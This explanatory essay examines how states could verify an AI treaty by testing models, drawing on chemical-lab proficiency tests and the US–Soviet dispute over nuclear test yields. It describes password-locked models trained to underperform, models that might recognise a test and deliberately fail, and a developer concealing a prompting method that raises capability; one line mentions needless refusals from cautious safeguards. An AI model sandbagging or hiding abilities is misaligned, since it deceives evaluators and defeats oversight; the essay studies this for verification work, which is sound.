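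The amount of sarin in a soil sample does not depend on who analyses it. A better instrument may detect a smaller trace, but two competent laboratories should reach the same answer. Two laboratories testing an AI model can get different results and both be right, because they may elicit its abilities differently. The likely errors also differ. The OPCW fails a laboratory for reporting a chemical that is not there, because a false alarm could lead to a grave accusation. A laboratory testing a model is more likely to miss an ability the model has, and it can do so without making any identifiable mistake.

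AI laboratories would therefore need proficiency tests of their skill at elicitation. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues built models that could serve this purpose. They trained the models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password, then checked whether the ability could be recovered without it. Further training on a few good examples was often enough. An international body could send such models to laboratories that want accreditation and turn down any laboratory that reports the ability as missing. Passing would show that a laboratory can find an ability hidden this way, though State B might hide one differently.

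A dangerous model is also riskier to send abroad than a vial of contaminated soil. Its weights may be worth billions to the company that trained it, and whoever receives them gains the capability the treaty was meant to forbid.

### Establishing which model it is

Before testing, State A and State B need to agree that the model in the laboratory is the one in dispute. For open weights this is fairly simple. Each side computes a hash of the files, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. If a single number in the weights differs, the hashes will almost certainly differ. The two sides also need to run the model in the same way. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national evaluators, advises testers to check this by comparing a few scores with published ones, as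 CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

A closed model is much harder, because State B could hand over a weaker one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way to rule this out with a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the weights and code it is running and signs it with a secret key. An inspector then compares the hash from the test with the hash from the data centre where State B's company serves its customers. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought the problem was solved in principle and a working version was one to four years away. But the feature then worked on only one Nvidia H100 chip at a time, and large models run on many chips at once. They also doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined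 government, which could sign any hash if it extracted the secret key.

Comparing hashes shows only whether two models are identical. Companies often modify a model between outside testing and release, and even the smallest change makes the hashes differ. Scher and Thiergart suggest tamper-proof records of every modification, which inspectors could use to tell whether the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. If State B's company sells access to the model, State A's testers can also repeat some of the tasks as customers to see whether the released model performs about as well as the tested one.

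None of these methods would reveal a better model that State B has kept secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding such models as a separate problem from checking the ones a state declares. It proposes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work, which states could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

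Evidence gathered through intelligence would have some of the same problems as the yellow rain evidence. Scher and Thiergart mention that a state could steal another's model and test it. If State A did this to State B, it could not easily show anyone else the weights without revealing how it got them, and State B could deny that they were ever its own. Outsiders would also have no way to tell whether State A had tampered with the files or trained the model further. Stolen weights would therefore be useful mainly as a reason to request a proper test.

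### Testing without handing over the weights

In a joint test, State B wants to keep the model's weights secret and State A wants to keep its test tasks secret. State A worries that State B could train the model on the tasks, and that a good set of hacking or biology tasks would reveal what State A's experts know.

A trusted execution environment could in theory protect both. The two governments would inspect and approve the test program beforehand, and the chip would run only that program and release only the agreed results. This suits a fixed list of questions but works much less well for elicitation, because testers keep changing the prompts and the harness, and may want to train the model further or look at its internal workings. The two governments would have to approve each change or agree in advance on everything the testers might do.

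For that kind of work, Scher and Thiergart prefer a lower-tech arrangement, in which inspectors work inside a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. Both governments would guard the building, and the weights would never leave it. Baker and colleagues also want small computing clusters that rival states can secure together, which they say still need to be built. The clusters can be small by industry standards because running a model for a test takes far fewer chips than training it. But State B may suspect that American chips contain backdoors. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to detect them, but say that checking a finished chip against its published design is still an unsolved problem.

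National evaluators already get deep access to closed models, but only from companies willing to give it. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI, the US evaluator, test models before release. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, and CAISI can test in classified facilities. Since March it has also worked with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate a model while keeping data confidential. All three companies are American and have reason to stay on good terms with Washington. A Chinese company would take a much bigger risk by giving CAISI the same access, and its government would probably forbid it.

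### Tests that neither side can rig

Held-out tasks, like those in CAISI's PortBench, are meant to keep State B's developers from training the model for the test. A more recent American example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which Scale AI developed with CAISSI, as CAISI is now called. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's Max Fenkell gives the risk of such training as the reason governments need their own tests.

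Keeping the test questions secret protects the accuser but not the accused. An American agency and an American company chose the DualChem questions, and a Chinese developer cannot check whether those questions suit American models better. This was also one of the complaints about PortBench.

A fairly simple procedure could deal with both suspicions, although no international body uses it for AI. Each government's experts write tasks to a common specification, and each government publishes a hash of its tasks before anyone has access to the model. State B also publishes a hash of the model to fix its version. A neutral operator draws tasks by lot from both sets only after all the hashes are published. The hashes show that nobody has altered the tasks or the model since, and the lot makes it hard to pick tasks that suit one side. Afterwards the two governments examine the drawn tasks and can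 object to any that were faulty. None of the drawn tasks can be reused, because State B has seen them.

How hard it is to replace test tasks depends on the subject. Mathematicians can write new questions fairly easily. A simulated corporate network takes engineers much longer to build, and a laboratory may own only a handful. Biology would probably be the hardest case, since neither government would want to show the other a list of the steps it thinks a weapon-maker would struggle with. For biology, the two sides might have to let a few cleared specialists from a third country see the tasks, and accept what they report.

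Drawing the tasks fairly does not settle what they measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings of the test. State A and State B could agree to use a set of tasks as the measure of an ability and still have a poor measure.

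### Letting both sides try

The chemical analogy helps least in deciding how much elicitation to do, so the two governments may do better to compete openly than to look for a neutral amount. Each could send a team to the trusted data centre, where both teams would get the same model, time and computing budget. When time runs out, each team would hand its harness and prompts to the operator, who would run both on tasks that neither team has seen.

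Practice tasks need to be kept separate from final tasks, because a team that keeps adjusting its prompts until the model passes a particular set may have found a setup that works only on those tasks. The network of national evaluators calls this kind of over-tuning one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using a handful of tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. This split works well with thousands of questions, but with a set of 40 hacking tasks it leaves only 8 to 12 for the result that decides the dispute.

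The higher success rate would be stronger evidence of what the model can do than the lower one. If State A's team produces a harness with which the model succeeds in 6 runs out of 10, the operator can run that harness again while State B watches, so State B need not take State A's word for the result. State B's team might get only 3 in 10 with its own harness, but that would not disprove State A's result. State B's engineers would be more useful searching State A's harness for a leaked password or a hint that gives away the route, and the operator could confirm anything they found.

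State B might also object that State A's team taught the model to hack by training it further. The operator could test this by giving the same extra training to a control, an older model that both governments accept cannot carry out the attack. If the older model then succeeded, the training probably supplied the skill. If it still failed, State B's objection would be weaker but not ruled out, because a more capable model may learn faster from the same examples.

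If neither team gets the model across the threshold, the exercise shows only what two teams could do in the time they had. Scher and Thiergart list proof that testers have elicited a model's full ability as one of the things needed, but add that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. If a model recognised the test and deliberately failed, both teams would underestimate it. Even if the model tried its best, somebody may publish a better harness the following month, which is one reason some draft treaties include review clauses.

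### Recording and publishing

The records of a joint test need to let someone who was not there work out why the model got the score it did. The network of national evaluators recommends keeping every input, output and interaction with the test environment, along with the model version, the exact code and all the settings. It also recommends recording which settings testers tried and dropped, and why. Without that record, State A and State B could not tell a team that ran twenty configurations and reported only the lowest score from one that ran a single configuration. Evaluators can go further and preregister, which means writing down the method and getting it approved before they see the model.

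A complete log does not guarantee that someone else can reproduce its results. Even when testers set a model to choose its most likely word every time, its answers can vary, for example with how the computer groups requests. Baker and colleagues treat exact replication as a separate technical problem, because an inspector who reruns a logged test and gets slightly different text needs to know whether somebody forged the log. Exact replication is probably unnecessary for a disputed success rate, because the operator can repeat the runs and check whether the rate is about the same.

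Deciding how much to publish is harder. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the case made by Canada's AI Safety Institute for being as open as possible about what an evaluation was for and how testers carried it out, while withholding dangerous material such as biology or hacking datasets and methods of getting past safeguards. In a dispute between states, the two governments and the technical secretariat could see the full logs in confidence, while everyone else received the method, the scores and a list of what had been withheld. Outside scientists would then be unable to check the evidence themselves, as Meselson did when he looked at the samples and noticed something that the government's experts had explained away.

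### What joint testing has shown so far

National evaluators have been testing models together since 2024, though never in a dispute. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise, in October and November of that year. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The scores below are their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions without an answer.

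| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after comparing logs | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The three teams shared their code and logs to find out why Singapore's mathematics score was lower. They traced the difference to the program that picked the final answer out of the model's text and the limit on how much the model could write. Fixing both reduced the gap from 6.5 points to 1.6.

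The teams compared notes, but the gap in reading remained. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. No team had made an error that the others could correct. The network's members discussed the trade-offs and recommended reporting the range of scores that different methods produce. That is sensible for research, but a treaty with a limit of 80 would have forbidden the model on the American result and allowed it on the other two.

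The second exercise, in 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran the tests on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Each institute then judged the answers in the languages its staff knew, and the institutes also had another AI model judge them. The human judgments varied too, as some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt a second time. The network also had to add a "not applicable" category for answers that fitted neither label.

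Judging became harder in the third exercise, in July 2025, which tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes agents that began to carry out a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question. Human judges failed them because they had started the task, but some AI judges passed them because they hadn't finished it. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin both were stricter. A rule allowing an AI judge to score a disputed test would therefore need to specify which AI judge to use and who checks it.

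The other half of that exercise tested hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 tasks, changing one setting at a time. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools made a significant difference. Doubling one model's token limit on the harder tasks barely helped it. A higher temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, hurt one model but not the other. These results offer only limited reassurance after the large effects of the harness on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the changes tested were fairly small. The models were also much weaker and solved few of the harder tasks, and a model that gets stuck early gains little from a higher token limit.

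Seah and colleagues also found that uncertainty in the average success rate stopped falling much after about five attempts per task. Treaty drafters should be careful with that figure because it comes from an average over dozens of tasks. On about half the tasks in the easier set, a model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. If the treaty's test were a single simulated network, as in the case of State A and State B, five attempts would provide very little information about the model's success rate.

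The joint work in 2026 has been smaller. South Korea and Singapore tested agents on 12 office and customer-service tasks, and *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) reported the results in January. According to Singapore AISI, agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle private data, so a score for success alone would have missed the problem. In July the whole network completed its first guidance on good practice, the document with the advice on logs and practice tasks. It covers automated tests of models but not how to interpret the results. It also refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, though a treaty on hacking would need tests of that kind.

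None of these exercises involved an unwilling participant. Most of the models were open, so the institutes did not have to establish which model they had or protect anyone's weights. No country stood to lose anything from a high score. When Singapore's mathematics result looked wrong, its team had every reason to help find the fault.

### Who is outside the network

The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, Russia and India are not members. The UK government says Britain coordinates the network's work. The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the second or third, although the third used American software for some of its hacking tasks.

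The network has also dropped "safety" from its name, changing from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The change might make it easier for a country that dislikes Western ideas of AI safety to work with the network. But its members do not claim to be neutral. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, said in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as well as good measurement science in the network's discussions.

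China could follow the network's public guidance on logs and practice tasks without joining. Accepting a score from the network's laboratories would be harder. The OPCW's list of laboratories carries some weight with Moscow and Beijing partly because Russian and Chinese laboratories have been on it and have taken the same tests as the others. No Chinese institute took part in the joint AI exercises, and there is no similar list for one to join.

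## From a measured result to a ruling

Suppose State A and State B run a joint test, and the model succeeds in 55 of 100 runs. The treaty forbids a success rate of 50% or more, but a model with a true rate of 45% could also get 55 successes by luck. Both governments can accept the result as accurate and still disagree about whether the model violates the treaty. To reach a ruling, they need a burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be.

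The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than ten years over a treaty that set a fixed limit on the size of nuclear explosions. American scientists could only estimate that size from a distance, and no court or council could decide between the two governments.

### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev (2007) writes in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the two delegations left the number blank in their draft for their leaders to agree on in person.

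*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the Americans arrived at the 150-kiloton limit. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he got to Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then learned overnight that the defense secretary would accept nothing lower than 150, and raised the offer to that. Seismologists could have monitored any of the three limits. The US government probably preferred 150 because it interfered least with American weapons development.

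Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said that they were keeping to the limit from 1976.

### From ground movement to kilotons

American scientists had no access to the Soviet test sites, so they estimated yields from the shaking. An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. Stations thousands of kilometres away record how far the ground moves. Seismologists turn that movement into a magnitude, on a scale where one extra unit means ten times as much movement, and average the magnitudes from many stations. To get from a magnitude m to a yield Y in kilotons, they use past explosions of known yield, which fall roughly along a line of the form

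m = a + b log₁₀ Y

The Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada and of some French tests in the Sahara, but of hardly any Soviet ones. The US government classified the constants a and b that it used. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote published values for explosions in hard rock at the main American and Soviet sites:

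- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y
- Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

The Semipalatinsk site includes the Shagan River area, where the Soviet Union held its largest tests after 1976. Suppose one of those tests had a magnitude of 6.1. On the Nevada line, log₁₀ Y is (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81, or 2.69, so the yield is about 490 kilotons. On the Semipalatinsk line, it is (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75, or 2.20, so the yield is about 160 kilotons. From the same seismic record, an analyst could accuse the Soviet Union of testing at more than three times the limit or only slightly above it.

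The rock under the two sites explains the difference. Nevada is geologically young, and the rock deep beneath it is so hot that it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. Kazakhstan sits on old, cold rock that passes the wave on, so an explosion there looks much bigger from a distance than an equal one in Nevada. The Americans had seen the same effect in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons.

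### One disputed constant

The simplest remedy was to subtract a correction from every Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada line. Much of the dispute was about how large that correction should be. For the magnitude 6.1 test, the published Nevada line gives these yields:

| Amount subtracted | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| 0 | 490 kt |
| 0.2 | 280 kt |
| 0.35 | 180 kt |
| 0.45 | 140 kt |

When the two countries began observing the treaty in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests reported Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the centre's estimates needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. *Yields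 of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives the official correction as 0.2 and argues for 0.35 to 0.45.

As van der Vink and Paine point out, the panel's caution made it less likely that an illegal test would look legal, but more likely that a legal test close to the limit would look illegal. The panel had in effect put the burden of proof on the Soviet Union, but a senator reading the yield estimates would not have noticed because it was built into a technical constant.

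Other government panels kept recommending a larger correction, and Washington raised it several times over the next decade. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by a research agency of Congress, describes these revisions as ordinary scientific improvement. Critics of the treaty disagreed, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complains that the Soviets nearly doubled the yields of their tests within a year after Washington halved its estimates.

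### The case for a violation

In the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Two observations supported this. Some explosions at Shagan River had much higher magnitudes than American 150-kiloton tests, and the largest magnitudes there had jumped from about 5.8 to 6.2 about two years after the limit took effect. If the Soviets had been testing right up to 150 kilotons before the jump, they must have been well over it afterwards.

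Officials also cited the margin of error in American yield estimates. They described the estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have a true yield as high as 300. But Van der Vink and Paine calculate that a 300-kiloton explosion has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below. A government planning to cheat could not rely on such an error, since it could just as easily make the test look twice as large as it was.

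In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the US arms control agency, told a House committee that the administration aimed to verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union was complying. The United States could not yet do that, he said, and "that is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". His argument depends on who carries the burden of proof. If the Soviet Union has to prove compliance beyond reasonable doubt, poor measurements count against it, even though they don't make a violation any more likely.

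### The seismologists' answer

Evernden and Marsh checked the P-wave estimates against Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet explosions, the uncorrected Nevada line gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did. P-wave travel times pointed to a correction of about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. Some evidence also came from outside seismology. American intelligence believed that new Soviet missiles carried warheads of 300 to 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, the Soviets appeared to have tested almost nothing of that size before deploying the missiles. A correction of 0.35 to 0.40 moved a group of five large tests into that range.

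The jump in magnitudes had innocent explanations too. The Office of Technology Assessment says the Soviets may have moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island. In its comparison of the two countries' records, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests came out above 150 kilotons with a correction below 0.35, as did about the same number of American tests when analysts used the same method. About half of the tests held exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would produce readings above it.

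Even with their preferred correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh estimated that the five largest Soviet tests averaged about 175 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. They thought that some detail of the rock or a slight error in the formula would probably explain the excess, and added that the Soviets would gain no technical advantage by testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150.

In *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (1991), the seismologist Lynn Sykes reached lower figures by combining P waves with another type of wave. He found that a single formula did not fit even the whole of Shagan River, so he divided the area into three parts with different corrections. He estimated five tests since 1976 at between 157 and 170 kilotons. He judged all of them consistent with compliance, but said his estimates were not accurate enough to establish an excess of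 10% or less. He thought he could have recognised a test above about 190 kilotons with high confidence.

One of those five was the explosion of 27 October 1984, which Sykes put at 170 kilotons. Three years earlier, in a table calculated for the 1988 congressional study, he and his colleagues had put it at 140 kilotons. The first estimate was below the limit and the later one above it, but his view of whether the Soviets had complied did not change.

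The seismologists who defended the Soviet record were a fairly small group, and some had a stake in the outcome. Van der Vink directed the congressional study, Sykes sat on its advisory panel, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted to show that scientists could monitor a test ban. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also studied the pattern of Soviet tests and concluded that it was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit, as its director told Congress. This conclusion is more persuasive because the laboratory had little reason to make a test ban look workable.

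### Slight and unintended breaches

The two governments had foreseen part of this problem. Designers cannot predict the exact yield of a new weapon, so an honest government could exceed the 150-kiloton limit by accident. According to its published records, the State Department instructed the US ambassador in Moscow, Walter Stoessel, to confirm that "one or two slight unintended breaches per year would not be considered a violation". American officials called this understanding the "whoops" clause. Either side could still ask for consultations about such a breach.

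Stoessel first obtained the understanding orally in October 1974. Fred Iklé, the director of the US arms control agency, did not hear about it until much later. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, he told the White House that he had learned of it only two months before and that, to his knowledge, it had not reached the government's Verification Panel either. The government sent the understanding to the Senate with the treaty in 1976.

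Neither side defined "slight". A test of 170 kilotons is 13% over the limit, and whether that is slight is a matter of opinion. "Unintended" is even harder for an outsider to judge, because seismic waves don't show what yield the designers planned. Most of the trouble came from uncertainty in measuring yields, which the clause does not address. It excuses a real yield of 155 kilotons from a bomb designed for 145, but gives an analyst no rule for handling a reading of 170 when the real yield might have been 145.

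Governments can allow for measurement error separately. German police deduct 3 km/h from a typical radar reading below 100 km/h before fining the driver. A similar deduction from American estimates of Soviet yields might have prevented some accusations, but Washington would have had to accept that a few real breaches would go unpunished. Testers can also leave a margin. Sykes found that many Soviet yields clustered near 138 kilotons, which may mean that the Soviets aimed somewhat below the limit.

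### Measuring at the test site

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates of a bomb's yield with CORRTEX, which uses a cable lowered into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface measure how fast it shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave. The administration said CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

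A CORRTEX estimate still depended on judgments by the people measuring. An error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Analysts also had to choose which few milliseconds of data to use. For an American explosion that had released 62 kilotons, a window of 4.5 milliseconds gave an average of 110 kilotons and one of 3.7 milliseconds gave 60. The congressional study concluded that ordinary seismology would be about as accurate as CORRTEX once scientists had calibrated it with a few Soviet explosions of known yield.

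In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its tests. In August, CORRTEX cables in Nevada measured an American explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons. The State Department still declared the test within the limit, and the chief American negotiator said it was clearly below. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the method America favoured had shown an American violation, while distant Soviet seismic stations had measured the planned yield of 140 kilotons.

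The American officials were probably right. With an error factor of 1.3, a 140-kiloton explosion can easily measure 163. They also knew how their own engineers had built the bomb, and used that knowledge to interpret the measurement. They had no such knowledge of Soviet bombs, but they had also been much less willing to accept that a high Soviet reading might be a measurement error. Sykes reports that when the Soviet Union held its half of the experiment in September, the Americans measured 115 kilotons on site and the Soviets measured 122.

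In June 1990, the two presidents signed a new protocol that gave each country the right to measure the other's tests on site when the planned yield was above 50 kilotons. The protocol allowed both the cable method and seismic stations on the testing country's territory. The Senate approved the treaty that September, and it entered into force in December. The Soviet Union had held its last test on 24 October, so it never tested under the new rules.

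By then the Bush administration had already softened the accusation, which no neutral body ever ruled on. In February 1990 the administration stopped speaking of "likely" violations and told Congress only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had been over the limit.

The treaty's original protocol might have resolved much of the dispute earlier, because it required both sides to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests. But the exchange was due only after ratification, and the Senate would not ratify the treaty, partly because senators doubted the yield estimates. Some experts also doubted that an exchange would help, since neither side could have independently checked the other's figures.

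### Six successes in ten runs

In the hypothetical AI case, State A's laboratory recorded 6 successes in 10 runs and State B's recorded 3, against a limit of 50%. Each laboratory used its ten runs to estimate the model's success rate over a very long series. Statisticians usually express the uncertainty in such an estimate as a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the result. The interval is about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10, and about 7% to 65% for 3 in 10. Both intervals include 50%, so neither result is enough to tell whether the model exceeds the limit.

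A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would succeed six or more times in about 38% of such tests, and three or fewer times in about 17%. If two laboratories ran the same test on it, their results would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time, so the gap between State A's and State B's results could be due to chance alone.

The ruling then depends on which side has to prove its claim. Suppose the treaty uses a common scientific standard, under which that side must produce a result that a model exactly on the 50% line would reach by luck no more than 5% of the time. If State A has to prove that the model crossed the line, it needs at least 9 successes in 10 attempts. Eight is not quite enough, because a model that succeeds half the time would get eight or more in 5.5% of tests. If State B's developer has to prove that the model is below the line, the model must succeed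 no more than once.

| Successes in 10 runs | If the accuser must prove crossing | If the developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 to 8 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 9 or 10 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Both laboratories' results fall in the middle row, where the ruling depends on who has the burden of proof. If the accuser has it, State A's 6 in 10 is not enough to prove a violation, and the model stays legal. If the developer has it, even State B's own 3 in 10 does not prove compliance, and the model is illegal. The treaty's drafters would therefore have decided the case when they assigned the burden, before anyone tested the model.

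### When more runs help

More runs shrink the middle row. How many a treaty needs depends on the smallest excess that it should reliably catch. The standard formula for the number of runs is

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the limit and p₁ is the true rate that the test should detect. The constant 1.645 sets a 5% risk of wrongly finding that a model exactly at the limit exceeds it, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a model whose true rate is p₁. With a limit of 50% and a true rate of 60%, the formula gives about 150 runs. State A would then need at least 86 successes in 150 runs, or just over 57%.

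150 runs would be affordable, at about $13,000 in total, if each cost the $85 or so that AISI's simulated network attack cost per attempt with Claude Opus 4.5. Halving the gap between a model's true rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, and so the cost. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 620 runs, and telling 52% from 50% takes nearly 3,900. However many runs the treaty requires, testers will still be uncertain about a model whose true rate is very close to 50%.

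The two sides would also have to fix the number of runs in advance. A government that could keep adding runs and stop when the total suited it would get a wrong ruling in its favor far more often than the 5% standard allows. A rule that accepts the best result from any competent laboratory has a similar weakness. Suppose ten laboratories each give ten runs to a model whose true success rate is 40%. There is an 84% chance that at least one laboratory will report 6 or more successes, and State A could honestly present that report. Repeating the test with fresh runs, using the setup from the laboratory with the best result, would address this.

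### When more runs do not help

Estimates of Soviet test yields were subject to two kinds of error. Random error makes some readings too high and others too low, so it shrinks as analysts combine readings. If each of n independent methods is accurate to within a factor of K, the combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√n). For example, combining three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Systematic error pushes every reading in the same direction. If the Americans had recorded a thousand Soviet explosions and applied a correction that was too small, they would have overestimated nearly all the yields.

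Differences in elicitation behave like systematic error, so more runs don't remove them. Suppose State A and State B each carry out 1,500 runs and still get 60% and 30%. State A's interval narrows to about 57–63% and State B's to about 28–32%. The disagreement is now harder to settle because neither side can attribute it to chance. State A may have got the higher result simply because its engineers wrote a better harness.

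Each bomb had a true yield, so seismologists could in principle remove their systematic error. Scientists with access to the test site could measure the yield directly and correct the formula. A model has no single true success rate, because the rate depends on the harness. Testing can show which harness works better, but the treaty has to specify which rate counts.

The congressional study warned that one side can exploit a systematic error if it knows about the error and the other side doesn't. In a nuclear test this would require unusual knowledge of the local rock, but an AI developer would ordinarily have such an advantage after months of working with its model. State B's company might know that a certain way of prompting the model raises its success rate to 90%, and not disclose it while two honest teams measure 30% and 40%. A treaty could therefore put the burden of proof for elicitation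 on the developer and the burden for chance error on the accuser. State B would have to disclose the best setup its company had found, and State A would have to show with enough runs that the model crosses the line when testers use that setup.

### What each mistake costs

A ruling can go wrong by condemning a model that is below the line or by clearing one that is above it. Suppose a false accusation costs F and a missed violation costs M, in whatever units the parties accept. If the chance that the model has crossed the line is p, declaring a violation has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. It is better to declare a violation when

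p > F / (F + M)

If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false accusation, a 10% chance that the model crossed the threshold is enough to rule that it did, but if a false accusation is nine times as bad, the chance has to exceed 90%. Assume for simplicity that every true success rate was equally likely before the test. Then State A's result of 6 successes in 10 puts the chance at 73%, and State B's 3 in 10 puts it at 11%. Either result would justify ruling that the model crossed the threshold under the 10% rule, and neither would under the 90% rule.

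Governments are unlikely to agree on F and M, and they had trouble doing so for nuclear tests. The Nixon and Ford administrations thought an occasional undetected breach would bring the Soviets little military benefit, so they accepted a factor-of-two error. Pentagon witnesses in the 1980s thought tests of 300 to 450 kilotons could matter a great deal, since most Soviet long-range missiles by then carried warheads of around 500 kilotons. Both groups were considering much the same instruments but worried about different violations.

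A missed violation involving an AI model may be impossible to undo. If a company publishes the weights of a model that can attack networks, no later ruling will recover the copies. A false accusation could cost a company most of its revenue from the model. It could also persuade State B that the treaty is a trade weapon, which would leave it little reason to let foreign testers in again.

Neither mistake matters much, though, when a model is very close to the limit. An attacker who can try three times would succeed about 83% of the time with a model whose rate is 45%, and about 91% of the time with one whose rate is 55%. Only the first model is legal, but a hospital's security staff would hardly notice the difference. Evernden and Marsh argued similarly that the Soviets had nothing to gain from an extra 25 kilotons. A tolerance margin does little harm in cases like these. The treaty could,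 for example, find a breach only above 60% and treat anything from 50% to 60% as a matter for consultation. Developers would then have an incentive to aim for 59%, so the drafters would have to set the limit low enough for 59% to be acceptable.

### The "cannot rule out" rule

Leading AI companies have put the burden of proof on themselves in some of their safety rules. They add safeguards when they can no longer rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, without waiting for proof. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, but it could not clearly rule this out. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions over biology with its ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help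 a novice cause severe harm.

The rule is sensible for a company judging its own model partly because mistakes do fairly little harm. If Anthropic was wrong about Claude Opus 4, it spent money on unnecessary safeguards and annoyed some customers with needless refusals. It could still sell the model, and nobody had accused it of anything. But when one government applies the rule to another, it makes a serious accusation. Burns used much the same reasoning about Soviet tests in 1988, when he went from being unable to confirm compliance to calling a violation likely.

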